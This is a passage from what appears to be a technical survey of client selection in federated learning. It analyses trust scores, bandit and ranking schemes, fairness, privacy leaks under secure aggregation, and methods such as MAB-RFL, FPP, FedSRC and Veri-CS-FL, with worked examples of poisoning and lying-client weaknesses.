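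That calculation also assumes that the server can recognise a phone when it returns, which it often can't. Recruiting more phones per round would give each phone a longer record, but would create far more work for everyone. The server could instead pool records by phone model or app version and use them to predict a new phone's starting score. Since almost every phone is new, that prediction would be nearly the only score it ever had.

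In a federation of 20 hospitals that all take part in every round, each hospital has 20 verdicts after 20 rounds. By then, the filter with error rates of 20% and 30% would separate most honest hospitals from malicious ones, if its mistakes were independent. With so few clients, however, one wrongful ban removes 5% of the federation and perhaps all the data on some group of patients. The operator also knows whom to contact at each hospital, so when a score falls, someone can inspect that hospital's server and data before anyone decides on a ban.

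The published tests are much closer to the hospital case than to the phone case. AFA's clients trained in every round, the four-pronged defence began with ten rounds in which every client took part, and FLARE's clients averaged 20 rounds each. A fleet of 100,000 cars, with 1,000 taking part in each of 1,000 rounds, would fall in between, and each car would receive ten verdicts on average. A car that sent only detectably bad updates would still typically not reach its sixth verdict until around round 600.

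## Turning evidence into a choice of participants

Once clients have trust scores, the server needs a rule for choosing which of them train next. In most schemes, a client gets new evaluations only by taking part, so a client that the rule leaves out can't improve its score. An early mistake may therefore exclude a trustworthy client permanently.

### Four rules applied to six clients

Suppose a server chooses three of six candidate clients in each round. The trust scores are beta scores, and the data value, also from 0 to 1, estimates how much rare and useful data a client holds. The server doesn't know what is in the second column.

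| Client | What it really is | Good verdicts | Bad verdicts | Trust score | Data value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honest, with ordinary data | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| B | An attacker who has behaved well so far | 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| C | An honest clinic with an old scanner | 6 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.9 |
| D | An honest newcomer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| E | Honest, but the filter wrongly flagged its only update | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
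| F | An attacker whom the filter usually catches | 1 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.4 |

The common rules give quite different results:

| Rule | Clients admitted | Clients that may never get another chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust score of at least 0.5 | A, B, C and D (the server draws three of them) | E and F |
| Three highest trust scores | A, B and C | D, E and F |
| Chance proportional to trust score | Any three: A in 82% of rounds, D in 43%, F in 17% | None |
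| Average of trust score and data value | C, D and A | B, E and F |

With the threshold of 0.5, a client stays eligible as long as it has at least as many good verdicts as bad ones. E lost its eligibility after one mistake by the filter, and this will happen often. If the filter wrongly flags 20% of honest updates and its mistakes are independent, the chance that an honest newcomer ever has more bad verdicts than good is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. Clinic C has two more good verdicts than bad, but if the filter flags it in 40% of rounds, its chance of eventually losing its eligibility is $(0.4/0.6)^3$, or about 30%. But the threshold removes attackers quickly. If the filter catches 70% of malicious updates, a malicious newcomer lasts two and a half rounds on average.

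Gradually discounting old verdicts while a client is idle doesn't bring E back at this threshold, because its score approaches 0.5 without reaching it. If the server lowers the threshold to 0.45 and multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, E returns after 15 idle rounds, but F returns after 31.

A different weakness of taking the highest scores is that the server always fills its three places. If A, B and C are offline, it admits D, E and F, however low their scores. When enough trusted clients are available, D has to wait until one of them drops out or loses trust.

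Selecting clients with probability proportional to their scores gives every client another chance to train, including F. Even if the filter catches F every time and the other scores stay the same, F will train in about 11 of the next 100 rounds, which may be too many if a backdoor needs just one undetected round.

The fourth rule selects the clinic and the newcomer because of their data, but it also lets a client make up for a bad record by claiming to have valuable data. If F reports a data value of 1.0 instead of 0.4, its average rises from 0.30 to 0.60 and it displaces A, whose average is 0.575. A server that combines criteria this way needs a separate minimum for trust and should not rely on clients to report the value of their own data.

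### MAB-RFL: drawing a chance for each client

MAB-RFL, the 2022 scheme by Wan and colleagues, treats the choice of clients as a multi-armed bandit problem. In that problem, a gambler facing slot machines with unknown odds must divide plays between machines that have paid out well and machines hardly tried. The server must likewise divide its places between clients with good records and clients with little track record.

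For each client $k$, the server keeps two counts, $B_k$ for updates judged benign and $M_k$ for updates judged malicious. Both start at 1. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The server draws a number $p_k$ between 0 and 1 from the beta distribution with parameters $B_k$ and $M_k$, separately for each client.
2. It admits client $k$ with probability $p_k$. If this leaves the round empty, it picks a random group of clients instead.
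3. The admitted clients train, and the server filters their updates.
4. It adds 1 to $B_k$ for each client that passes and 1 to $M_k$ for each client that fails.

The filter in step 3 first screens for colluders by linking any two updates that point in similar directions and rejecting the largest linked group. It then divides the remaining clients into two clusters and rejects the smaller one, unless their average directions are similar enough.

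Wan and colleagues argue that the draw keeps newcomers in play because the beta distribution is wide when the counts are small, so a client with a short record will sometimes draw a high number. It will draw a low number just as easily, however, and over both steps the two effects cancel:

$$P(\text{admit } k) = \int_0^1 p\, f(p;B_k,M_k)\,dp = \frac{B_k}{B_k+M_k}$$

Here $f$ is the density of the beta distribution. The result is its mean, which is the ordinary beta score, so the server could skip the draw and admit each client with a probability equal to its score. A newcomer trains in half of all rounds, and so does a client with 49 good and 49 bad verdicts, although the server has far more evidence about the second client. Newcomers can still be selected under MAB-RFL because they start at 0.5 and no score ever falls to zero.

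Uncertainty does help newcomers in Thompson sampling, the older method that MAB-RFL adapts. Thompson sampling also draws a number for each candidate, but then picks the highest. The newcomer D gets a higher number than A in 5% of rounds. A client with 49 good and 49 bad verdicts has a narrow distribution, so it gets a higher number than A in only about eight rounds in a million.

Wan and colleagues considered selecting the clients with the $m$ highest draws, but rejected the idea because they wanted $m$ to equal the number of honest clients, which the server doesn't know. A server could instead set $m$ to the number of clients it has room for. Uncertainty would then affect selection as intended, and the server would control the size of the round, which MAB-RFL leaves open. In MAB-RFL, about half of new clients train in the first round, or about 25 out of 50, so a pool of a million new phones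 would put about half a million in that round.

MAB-RFL reduces the number of malicious clients that train but never bans a client. If the filter catches a malicious client every time, that client's chance of admission falls from 1/2 to 1/3, then to 1/4 and so on, but it still trains in about a dozen of the first 100 rounds. With 15 malicious and 35 honest clients and a perfect filter, the malicious clients would do about 5% of the local training, compared with 30% under random selection. Clients have to trust that the server makes its draws honestly, unless the server uses a verifiable random draw.

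### How well MAB-RFL worked

The experiments ran for 100 rounds with 50 clients, of which 10% to 48% were malicious, and an uneven mix of labels. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 48% malicious clients. DnC, a filter from 2021, finds the main direction in which updates differ and removes the updates furthest along it. The attack in the last row adapts the malicious updates to a known filter.

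| Attack | Krum | DnC | MAB-RFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 26.82% | 67.45% | 73.78% |
| Little is enough | 10.00% | 40.59% | 73.68% |
| Updates adapted to a known filter | 10.00% | 60.35% | 67.90% |

With no attackers, MAB-RFL reached 76.33% accuracy, close to the 77.02% of plain averaging. These results were strong for 2022, but the paper overstates them. Wan and colleagues write that the attacks had no impact on MAB-RFL on CIFAR-10, but the adapted attack lowered its accuracy by 8.4 percentage points. With 30% malicious clients, MAB-RFL and DnC had nearly equal accuracy under the same attack, at 70.35% and 70.28%.

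The competing methods in these tests differed in both their filters and how they chose clients, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of clients contributed. Only the paper's uneven toy comparison between random and honest-only rounds isolates that effect. The later four-pronged defence provides better evidence, and there selecting clients by their record made only a modest difference. None of the three attacks was designed to exploit the selection rule, for example by sending honest updates until $B_k$ was large.

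### SecureFedPROM: a gate, then a ranking

*SecureFedPROM* (Tahir, Mawla and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem of client F in two separate steps. Attribute-based access control first determines which clients may take part. The server then ranks those clients with PROMETHEE, a method from the 1980s for decisions with conflicting goals.

PROMETHEE compares the candidates in pairs. For each criterion $j$, a preference function $P_j(a,b)$ gives a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly $a$ is preferable to $b$. In the simplest version, it is 1 if $a$ is better and 0 otherwise. The operator chooses a weight $w_j$ for each criterion, with all weights adding up to 1, and the pairwise preference is

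$$\pi(a,b) = \sum_j w_j\,P_j(a,b)$$

The net flow of a client is its average preference over the other $n-1$ candidates, minus their average preference over it:

$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}\big[\pi(a,b)-\pi(b,a)\big]$$

The server admits the clients with the highest net flows. Suppose clients A, C and D have passed the gate, and the operator weights trust at 0.5, data value at 0.3 and training time at 0.2.

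| Client | Trust score | Data value | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.2 | 8 minutes |
| C | 0.58 | 0.9 | 12 minutes |
| D | 0.50 | 0.8 | 5 minutes |

A has more trust than C and trains faster, so $\pi(A,C) = 0.5+0.2 = 0.7$. C has better data, so $\pi(C,A) = 0.3$. In the same way, $\pi(A,D)$ and $\pi(D,A)$ are both 0.5, $\pi(C,D)$ is 0.8 and $\pi(D,C)$ is 0.2. The net flows are

$$\phi(A) = \frac{0.4+0}{2} = 0.2, \qquad \phi(C) = \frac{-0.4+0.6}{2} = 0.1, \qquad \phi(D) = \frac{0-0.6}{2} = -0.3$$

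With two places to fill, the server takes A and C.

C's lead over D depends on very small differences, 0.08 in trust and 0.1 in data value, which the simple preference function counts as much as large ones. An operator can instead use a graded function, such as one that rises in proportion to the difference and reaches 1 at a difference of 0.4. Using this function for trust and data value changes the net flows to 0.18 for A, 0.01 for D and −0.19 for C, which puts D in second place. Because the choice of preference functions can change which clients train, the operator should test several before relying on a ranking.

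Another weakness of PROMETHEE, which matters more when attackers are present, is that a client's net flow depends on which other clients are being ranked. Suppose someone registers a second client identical to D. A has no advantage over either of them, but C has an advantage of 0.6 over both. With four candidates, A's net flow falls to 0.13 and C's rises to 0.27, so C overtakes A even though neither has changed. An attacker who controlled C could improve its position by registering suitable extra clients, even if those clients never trained. The gate has to stop such a Sybil attack before the ranking begins.

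Tahir and colleagues report that SecureFedPROM improved model accuracy by 7.19% and outperformed other selection protocols. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better security, because choosing clients with better data can raise accuracy even when nobody is attacking. *Multi-Criterion Client Selection for Efficient Federated Learning* (2024) describes an earlier version without the gate, which ranked clients by system resources, network conditions and data quality. That version also beat other selection protocols on accuracy.

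*On-demand Crowdsourced Federated Learning over Edge Devices* (Tahir, 2025) covers ranking and access control in separate chapters. The ranking chapter compares accuracy and training time, including how the criteria weights affect both. The access control chapter tests accuracy on handwritten characters when attackers flip labels, scale up gradients or send random ones. For an operator mainly worried about poisoning, attack tests like these matter more than the ranking comparisons.

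The word "trust" needs the same care. In *TRAIL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a client's trust level is a forecast of how long its device will keep working before it fails, based on measurements such as its training accuracy and lost data packets. *TRAIL* admits only clients whose trust level is above a threshold, then assigns them to servers with a greedy algorithm. It reports 8.7% better test accuracy than rival methods. But an attacker with a fast computer and a good connection could have a very high trust level.

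### Preparing for a trusted client to turn

The rules so far can't protect the server from client B, because B's record is as clean as A's. *When Zero-Trust Meets Federated Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method meant to limit the damage a trusted client can do if it turns malicious.

They start with a trust score that allows more than two verdicts. After each round, the server rates a client as dissatisfying, neutral or satisfying, and older ratings fade by a factor of 0.9 per round. Where good and bad verdicts lead to a beta distribution, three or more levels lead to its generalisation, the Dirichlet distribution. If $\alpha_n$ is the count for level $n$ and $\tau_n$ is the value the operator gives that level, the trust score is

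$$V = \frac{\sum_n \tau_n\,\alpha_n}{\sum_n \alpha_n}$$

Zhang and colleagues set the values at 0.01, 0.14 and 0.85, so no client can score above 0.85. If a newcomer starts with a count of 2 for each level, its trust is 0.33. After ten satisfying rounds, ignoring the fading, the counts are 2, 2 and 12, and its trust is 0.66. The extra level lets the server record a doubtful update without treating it as an attack, which could help an honest clinic like C.

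The server drops every client below a threshold. It then chooses the weights $p_k$ of the others in the average so that the worst possible betrayal by one client does as little harm as possible:

$$\min_{p}\ \max_k\ \big[A_1\,p_k\sigma_k + A_2\,(p_k\sigma_k)^2\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k p_k V_k \ge \theta,\quad \sum_k p_k = 1$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the random noise that client $k$ would add to its update if it betrayed the server. The constants $A_1$ and $A_2$ come from a bound on how much such noise slows training. The threshold $\theta$ is the lowest average trust the operator will accept.

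If all clients could add equally strong noise, the server would only have to keep the largest weight as small as possible. Take three clients with trust scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Equal weights give an average trust of 0.63, so if $\theta$ is 0.6, each client gets a third. If $\theta$ is 0.66, the best weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The server takes weight from the least trusted client and splits it equally between the other two. This avoids the extra influence that AFA gives to a betrayer with a long clean record.

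The paper's mathematics has a gap, though. Its formula for the noise makes $\sigma_k$ inversely proportional to $p_k$, so the product $p_k\sigma_k$ is the same whatever weight the server chooses, and changing the weights has no effect on the quantity the server is trying to minimise. The method works as described only if $\sigma_k$ is fixed, and the server would have to guess its value before any betrayal happens.

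Zhang and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with 50 clients, one of whom started adding subtle noise after earning trust. The final error was lower than with no defence and higher than with no attack. They didn't compare the method with equal weights, the simplest way of limiting a client's influence, so the test doesn't show whether the optimisation improves on that. It also provides little evidence about backdoors. An attacker with a small weight can make up for it by sending a larger update, so the server needs to limit the size of updates too.

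### What the model loses when clients are excluded

A selection rule can harm the model even if every client it admits is honest. Suppose a federation has 80 city hospitals and 20 rural clinics with equal amounts of data, and the model has one parameter. The best value for patients in the city is 0.50 and for rural patients it is 1.00. The average over all clients is

$$0.8\times 0.50 + 0.2\times 1.00 = 0.60$$

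The clinics have older computers and unusual data, so the selection rule admits only 30% of them but 90% of the hospitals. That leaves 72 hospitals and six clinics, and the average falls to 0.54. If the rule excludes all the clinics, it falls to 0.50. With the squared distance from the best value as the measure of error, the results are:

| Clients admitted | Shared value | Error for city patients | Error for rural patients | Error over everyone |
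|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
| 72 hospitals and 6 clinics | 0.54 | 0.001 | 0.213 | 0.044 |
| 80 hospitals only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 |

An operator who tests the model on data from city hospitals will see the error fall to zero and conclude that the selection rule works well. The operator will see the harm to rural patients only by including them in the test data in the right proportion or by reporting their results separately.

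As a rough comparison, suppose two of the 20 clinics in the same example are malicious. Excluding all 20 moves the average from 0.60 to 0.50. To move it equally far in either direction, the two attackers would each have to send −4.0 or 6.0, while every honest client sends 0.50 or 1.00. Even a simple limit on the size of updates would stop that. Excluding a whole group to remove a few crude attackers therefore does more harm than the attack would. An operator who fears a backdoor has a better reason to be strict, because a backdoor needn't shift the average noticeably.

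The server can correct for unequal admission by giving more weight to the clients it admits less often. In the example, a clinic's chance of admission is a third of a hospital's, so the server triples the weight of the six clinics it admitted, and the average returns to 0.60. The correction assumes that those six resemble the 14 that were rejected, and it can't work if the rule excludes every clinic. It also triples the influence of any malicious clinic among the six.

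Exclusion is also unfair to the owners, because people with old phones or in small clinics may have to use a model that learned little from data like theirs. *Fair Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Bouzamoucha, Ktata and Zhioua, 2025) uses a multi-armed bandit to spread participation more evenly and to balance accuracy against fairness between demographic groups. But a bandit built for fairness rewards different things from MAB-RFL, so anyone who wants to combine their goals must decide how to treat a client that serves a neglected group but often fails the filter.

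### Admitting doubtful clients early

One compromise is to let clients with middling trust scores take part for a while and then drop them. *Risk-Aware Accelerated Wireless Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Clients* (Ads, ElSawy and Hassanein, 2024) studies this for phones that send their updates to a cellular base station. Clients with a trust score of 0.9 or above are classed as fully trusted, those at 0.3 or below as malicious, and those in between as risky. The base station never admits malicious clients.

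During training, the base station loosens its requirement for signal strength and tightens its requirement for trust. It starts with clients that have strong radio signals, because they can upload quickly, and gradually lowers the required signal strength to bring in data from phones further away. At first, it accepts both trusted and risky clients, but it keeps only the trusted ones once accuracy on its own test data drops below that of several preceding rounds.

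In simulations with handwritten digits, Ads and colleagues compared three policies. Using only trusted clients throughout slowed training and gave a less accurate model. Keeping the risky clients in throughout worked well at first, but their errors built up and degraded the model. Starting with both groups and finishing with only the trusted clients gave the highest accuracy, and its advantage grew as average trust fell.

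The simulated trust scores explain much of this. Ads and colleagues drew them from three beta distributions. The share of clients scoring at least 0.9 is 69% in the most trustworthy population, 41% in the middle one and 27% in the least trustworthy one. The strict policy therefore excluded almost three quarters of the clients in the least trustworthy population, though few of those scored below the lower limit of 0.3.

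The simulated risky clients also did little harm. Each one multiplied its model's parameters by $1+(1-\Omega)/10$, where $\Omega$ is its trust score, so a client with a score of 0.5 made them 5% too large. Because the score exactly determined the harm, the scores were never wrong. A real attacker with a middling score might plant a backdoor during the early rounds. This wouldn't lower accuracy on ordinary test data, so the base station would have no signal to remove the risky clients. Training with trusted clients afterwards may weaken the backdoor, but the simulations didn't test that.

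Ads and colleagues noticed that dropping the risky clients didn't bias the model towards the remaining ones. They suggest this is because the remaining clients had examples of the same digits. But the rural clinics in the two-group example hold data that no other client has, so if they were dropped, the final rounds could undo what the model had learned from them. A server can check for this before it drops any clients by measuring accuracy separately for each group.

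### Choosing for security and coverage together

Some researchers build coverage into the selection rule. *PNCS* (2025) proposes comparing clients' gradients in pairs and argues that diversity among the chosen clients is often a better criterion than agreement, because gradients that point in different directions can complement one another. Filters such as Krum do the opposite, favouring updates that resemble their neighbours. Each approach is reasonable for its purpose, but a malicious update can also differ sharply from the rest, so a rule that seeks only diversity may give attackers an advantage.

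*Robust federated learning client selection with combinatorial class representations and data augmentation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Grace, a method that tries to meet both goals with one rule. Each client first treats its local model to make it more resistant to backdoors. The client then extracts a representation of each class, which summarises how the model encodes, say, all its pictures of cats. The server compares these representations and looks for a combination of clients that leaves out malicious ones and includes those with unusual, valuable data. Grace improved defence by more than 50% over leading backdoor defences, and accuracy by up to 3.19% over other selection schemes.

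Judging classes separately makes sense because a clinic with rare cases should differ from the others mainly in those classes, whereas a backdoor that labels green cars as birds should distort the class "bird". But as with WAFFLE, an attacker may be able to send the server a made-up summary. Grace also needs a local model before the server can choose participants, so it saves less work than a check of identity or software.

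The server can protect coverage more simply by reserving places for each group and picking the most trusted clients within it. With 20 places per round, the server in the two-group example could take 16 hospitals and four clinics, which restores the average to 0.60 without changing any client's weight. If it rotates among the 72 hospitals and six clinics that passed its checks, each hospital trains in 22% of rounds and each clinic in 67%. An attacker who passes as a rural clinic would then take part three times as often as one who passes as a hospital, so the server should verify each client's group instead of letting the client choose.

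## What clients reveal when they are judged

A server that chooses clients by trust has to collect information about them. People adopt federated learning to keep information with its owners, so the operator needs a reason for each thing the server stores and a date for deleting it.

### What the server stores, and for how long

| Evidence | What it reveals | Who could misuse it | How long the server needs it |
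|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting identifier | Which updates came from the same client | The operator, or anyone who obtains the database | As long as the client's score or ban applies |
| Record of participation | When the client was online and how fast it responded | Anyone who wants to track the owner | The last few rounds in which the client took part |
| Weaknesses of the device | Which known flaws would let an attacker in | An intruder or a dishonest employee | Until the server has decided whether to admit the client |
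| Summary of the data | Old equipment, rare cases or poor data | A competitor, or someone trying to reconstruct the data | Once, unless the server compares later answers with it |

A few months of participation times show roughly when a phone's owner sleeps and is at home, because phones train only while charging, idle and on wi-fi. Most scoring rules don't need such a long record. *VARS-FL* (2026) ranks clients by the average of their last five quality scores and a count of the rounds they took part in. If a rule multiplies the weight of old verdicts by 0.9 each round, a verdict has less than 1% of its original weight after 44 rounds. The server can keep two running totals for each client and delete the dates.

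Some schemes collect much more information than they need to judge whether a client is trustworthy. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), a system without a central server, the node that starts a round scores the other nodes it knows. Reputation makes up 30% of the score, and the rest comes from hardware, current load and network delay. Every node that starts a round therefore receives these details, and erasing them would require all of those nodes to delete their copies.

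A stored list of vulnerable devices is the most dangerous of these records. If ten of 1,000 enrolled machines have a particular flaw, the list lets an attacker go straight to those ten instead of probing about 100 machines to find each one, which may attract attention. The server should therefore check a device's software against its rule, tell the owner what to patch and delete the details. It needs to keep only the result's expiry date for admitted clients, and it doesn't need to store refusals.

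Methods differ in how long the server needs a summary of the data. WAFFLE uses its 16-number summary once, before the first round. FedChallenger stores hashes of individual data points for as long as the client takes part. Anyone with the hashes and a copy of a photograph can check whether the client holds that photograph.

### Why a personal history conflicts with privacy

To build a trust score from past updates, the server has to know which client sent each update and recognise that client when it returns. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the updates, so it can't tell who sent what, and anonymity keeps it from recognising returning clients. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026), for example, bases reputation on a filter's results, so the server must examine each update separately and know which client sent it.

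Secure aggregation doesn't fully hide individual updates if the server also knows who took part. In the earlier example, the server received a total of 570 from clients A, B and C without learning that C had sent 90. Suppose only A and B train in the next round and send the same values. The total is now 480, and the server can subtract it from 570 to get C's 90.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) studies this leak over many rounds. It shows that a server that picks a fixed number of clients at random each round can usually recover every client's model after about as many rounds as there are clients, so about 20 rounds for 20 hospitals. The result assumes that the clients' models stay the same from round to round, which is roughly true once training has nearly converged. If the models are still changing, the server gets a poorer estimate.

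Choosing clients by trust can expose a single client's contribution, even in a federation where everyone normally takes part. If the server drops one of 20 hospitals as suspicious, subtracting the new sum of contributions from the previous one gives roughly that hospital's last contribution.

To prevent the leak, So and colleagues put clients in fixed groups that always take part together. With groups of two, the server can learn at most the sum of a pair's models. But this leaves little room for choosing by trust. A server that picks six of 12 clients has 924 possible selections, compared with 20 if it has to pick three of six fixed pairs. When a client loses the server's trust, its honest partner has to leave too. If the server forms new pairs instead, comparing sums from before and after the change may reveal individual models again.

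### FPP's scores for whole rounds

A server can also score clients using summed updates and participation records. In *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020) give each participant in a round a point if that round improves the model more than the previous one did. Participants lose a point if the next round improves the model more than theirs did, and another if their own round makes the model worse. In image tests with 5, 25 and 100 clients, these rules ranked clients by data quality better than chance, but the rankings became less accurate as the number of clients grew.

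Pejó and colleagues regard this as a privacy leak, although they also suggest using the scores to detect misbehaviour. Their remedies include having every client take part in every round and hiding who took part. Hiding participation would make this kind of scoring impossible.

Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, use the same kind of inference as a defence. Their method, FPP, starts every client with a score of 1. In their main tests, with 12 clients, each round goes as follows:

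1. The server draws nine clients, favouring those with high scores. Each reports the current model's loss, a measure of its error, on the client's own data.
2. If the average loss is more than 1.25 times that of the last accepted model, the server goes back to that model. It multiplies the score of every client that trained in the failed round by 0.85.
3. Otherwise, it keeps the new model and multiplies those clients' scores by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.
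4. The six clients with the highest losses among the nine train next, and the server receives only the sum of their updates.

Suppose an attacker and an honest client train in the same failed round. Both scores drop to 0.85. The honest client's next round succeeds, and since 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1, its score returns to 1. The attacker's next round fails too, so its score drops to 0.72. After $n$ failed rounds, the attacker's score is $0.85^n$.

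The separation slows down because the server invites the attacker less often as its score falls. The table assumes that one of the 12 clients is the attacker, that a round fails exactly when the attacker trains, that honest clients' scores stay at 1, and that losses don't affect which six of the nine train.

| Attacker's failed rounds | Attacker's score | Average rounds so far | Chance that the attacker trains next | Chance that an honest client's next round fails |
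|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 50% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.44 | 12 | 32% | 28% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 32 | 17% | 15% |
| 15 | 0.09 | 72 | 8% | 7% |
| 18 | 0.05 | 115 | 5% | 4% |

Assumpcao and Villas report final scores of around 0.05 for the attacker and at least 0.85 for honest clients, which fits the last row. The model reached about 80% accuracy when the attacker sent noise or reversed its updates. Trimmed mean did about as well, but it cannot work with secure aggregation. FPP's privacy protection wastes training, because the server discards honest updates along with the attacker's. By the last row, it has discarded 108 training runs, 90 of them by honest clients.

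More attackers would make this much worse. An honest client's score tends to rise only if fewer than about 53% of its rounds fail. With two attackers among the 12 clients, about 73% of an honest client's rounds fail at first, so honest scores drop too, although more slowly than the attackers' scores. The server also discards 77% of all rounds at the start. Large rounds have the same problem because they often include an attacker even when few clients are malicious. FPP therefore suits small rounds with very few attackers, and the tests never used more than one attacker.

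A malicious client can also lie about its loss. If eight clients report a loss of 1 and the ninth reports more than 3.25, the average exceeds 1.25, so the server discards a good model and lowers the scores of the clients that trained it. If an attack instead raises the true loss to 1.4 and the ninth client reports zero, the average is 1.24 and the server accepts the poisoned model. Using the median loss would prevent both tricks if only one client lies. It wouldn't help against backdoors that don't change the loss, and Assumpcao and Villas leave backdoors to future work.

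FPP also reveals more than the sums do, because the server sees each client's loss. A high loss may show that a clinic has unusual patients or poor records.

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) gets more detail from sums by using overlapping groups of clients. Suppose nine clients are arranged in a three-by-three grid, and the server learns the sum of the updates in each row and each column. If one row and one column look bad, the attacker is where they cross. The server can't work out any single client's update from the six sums. But if there are two attackers in different rows and columns, four clients come under suspicion, two of them honest. Smaller groups make attackers easier to identify but hide each client among fewer others.

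### Noise in FLARE

In FLARE, clients add random noise to their updates instead of hiding them in a sum. If an update is longer than $C$, the client first scales it down to length $C$. The client then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every parameter. The server calculates the client's reputation from the noisy version, so it can still link updates to clients and keep a history.

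The noise's effect on detection is unknown, because Younesi and colleagues don't compare detection rates with and without it. They report that removing the noise lowered the model's accuracy by 1.77 percentage points on average, which is strange because adding noise normally lowers accuracy. They conclude that privacy and robustness don't conflict in their design. They also leave $\sigma$ out of their table of settings, so the result doesn't show how much privacy the clients had.

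A rough calculation suggests that there is a conflict for large models. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma C\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. FLARE's CIFAR-10 network has 11.2 million, so with $\sigma=0.001$ the noise is already 3.3 times as long as the longest permitted update. Two identical updates of that length, each with its own noise, have a cosine similarity of only about

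$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2 d} = \frac{1}{1+11.2} \approx 0.08$$

FLARE's consistency value depends on this kind of comparison, so it would lose most of its signal. Yet the noise gives almost no protection. An observer could easily tell which of two possible updates a client sent if they were a distance $C$ apart, because that is 1,000 standard deviations of the noise. Enough noise to confuse the observer would make the reputation calculation useless.

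*DPxFin* (2026), a system for detecting money laundering, also scores noisy updates and then assigns more noise to clients with lower reputations. It sorts clients into tiers at the 50th and 70th percentiles, so many clients fall into the lowest tier even if everyone is honest. The extra noise may keep them there by making their next updates look less consistent too. The system also gives the most trusted clients the least privacy, because their updates get the least noise.

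### FedSRC's clients judge themselves

Talukder, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clients*, object that profiling clients requires identifiers, which allow the server to track them over time. In their method, FedSRC, clients decide whether their own data is good enough. The server collects losses from the previous round without learning whose they are. It takes the median, adds a multiple (for example 1.5) of the losses' standard deviation and sends clients the result as a threshold. Each client tests the shared model on its own data and trains only if its loss is below the threshold. A client above the threshold still takes part occasionally, for example 10% of the time, so that unusual data is not permanently excluded.

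This works for poor data because bad images or wrong labels usually produce a high loss. A clinic with a broken scanner can discover the problem and sit out without telling anyone. In tests with 30% bad clients, accuracy on handwritten characters was 78.0%, compared with 74.9% for plain averaging. But the threshold in these tests was adjusted to keep about 70% of clients in, which requires knowing roughly how many are good.

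The reported savings of 30% in communication and 55% in computation are maximums. The 30% comes from a test in which 60% of clients were bad. All clients still download the model, so if the bad ones skip only their uploads, the saving is half of 60%, or 30%. With 30% bad clients, the same reasoning gives a saving of 15%.

FedSRC also adjusts the threshold for clients with an uneven mix of classes. Talukder and colleagues say this makes it easier for these clients to join, but their formula makes it harder. It multiplies the threshold by $1-\beta H$, where $H$ is higher for more uneven data and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With a threshold of 2.0, $\beta=0.3$ and $H=0.5$, the client needs a loss below 1.7 instead of 2.0. Anyone implementing the method has to decide whether to follow the formula or the stated aim.

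Self-judgement doesn't stop a malicious client, which can ignore a high loss, train anyway and send any update it likes. Talukder and colleagues assume that attackers may tamper with a client's sensors but not with the device that runs the training. For attackers who can tamper with the device, they suggest adding a filter on the server. If updates arrive anonymously, though, the server can reject a bad update but can't lower the sender's score or stop inviting it.

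A client that lies about its loss can also disable the check for everyone else. Suppose nine clients report losses of 1 and one falsely reports 100. The median stays at 1, but the standard deviation around it rises to 31.3, which puts the threshold at 48. Almost every client with bad data can then take part. The server could prevent this by using a measure of spread that ignores extreme values.

### Veri-CS-FL proves a model's score

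A zero-knowledge proof can stop a client from lying about one particular calculation. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning*, use one to choose which clients may upload their models. Their method, Veri-CS-FL, has four steps:

1. The server trains a benchmark model on a small, clean dataset of its own and sends it to every client.
2. Each client trains its own model and calculates the cosine similarity between the two. It sends the server a hash of its model and a proof that the similarity is correct.
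3. The server checks the proofs and asks the clients with the highest similarities for their models.
4. It checks each uploaded model against the hash, so a client can't substitute a different one.

The proof shows only that a model with a given hash has the stated similarity to the benchmark, not that the client trained it honestly, that its data was genuine or that the model has no backdoor. A client could copy the benchmark, prove a perfect similarity of 1 and rank first without training. Wang and colleagues assume honest training and refer to separate zero-knowledge proofs that could enforce it, which would add computation.

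Every client trains before the server makes its choice, so Veri-CS-FL saves uploads but not local training, and creating the proof adds work. The proof is only 128 bytes and the server can check it in milliseconds, whatever the size of the model, but the time to create it grows with the model. Wang and colleagues measured that time for up to 4,096 parameters, and FLARE's CIFAR-10 network has about 2,700 times as many.

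Total traffic doesn't fall, because every client also downloads the benchmark. With 20 clients and four uploads, a round takes 44 model transfers. Without the benchmark, it would take 40 even if all 20 clients trained and uploaded. The method makes sense mainly where uploading is much slower than downloading.

In tests on images with varying amounts of noise, choosing the best four of 20 clients gave higher accuracy than choosing four at random. The method also protects the clients it rejects, since the server sees only their hashes and similarities. But the chosen clients have to upload readable models so that the server can check the hashes, which rules out ordinary secure aggregation.

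### Random selection and differential privacy

Choosing clients by trust also weakens a privacy guarantee that can benefit from random selection. A training method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if adding or removing one client's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Clients or the server usually add noise to achieve this guarantee, but random selection reduces the amount they need. As *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) explains, a client that sits out a round has perfect privacy for that round.

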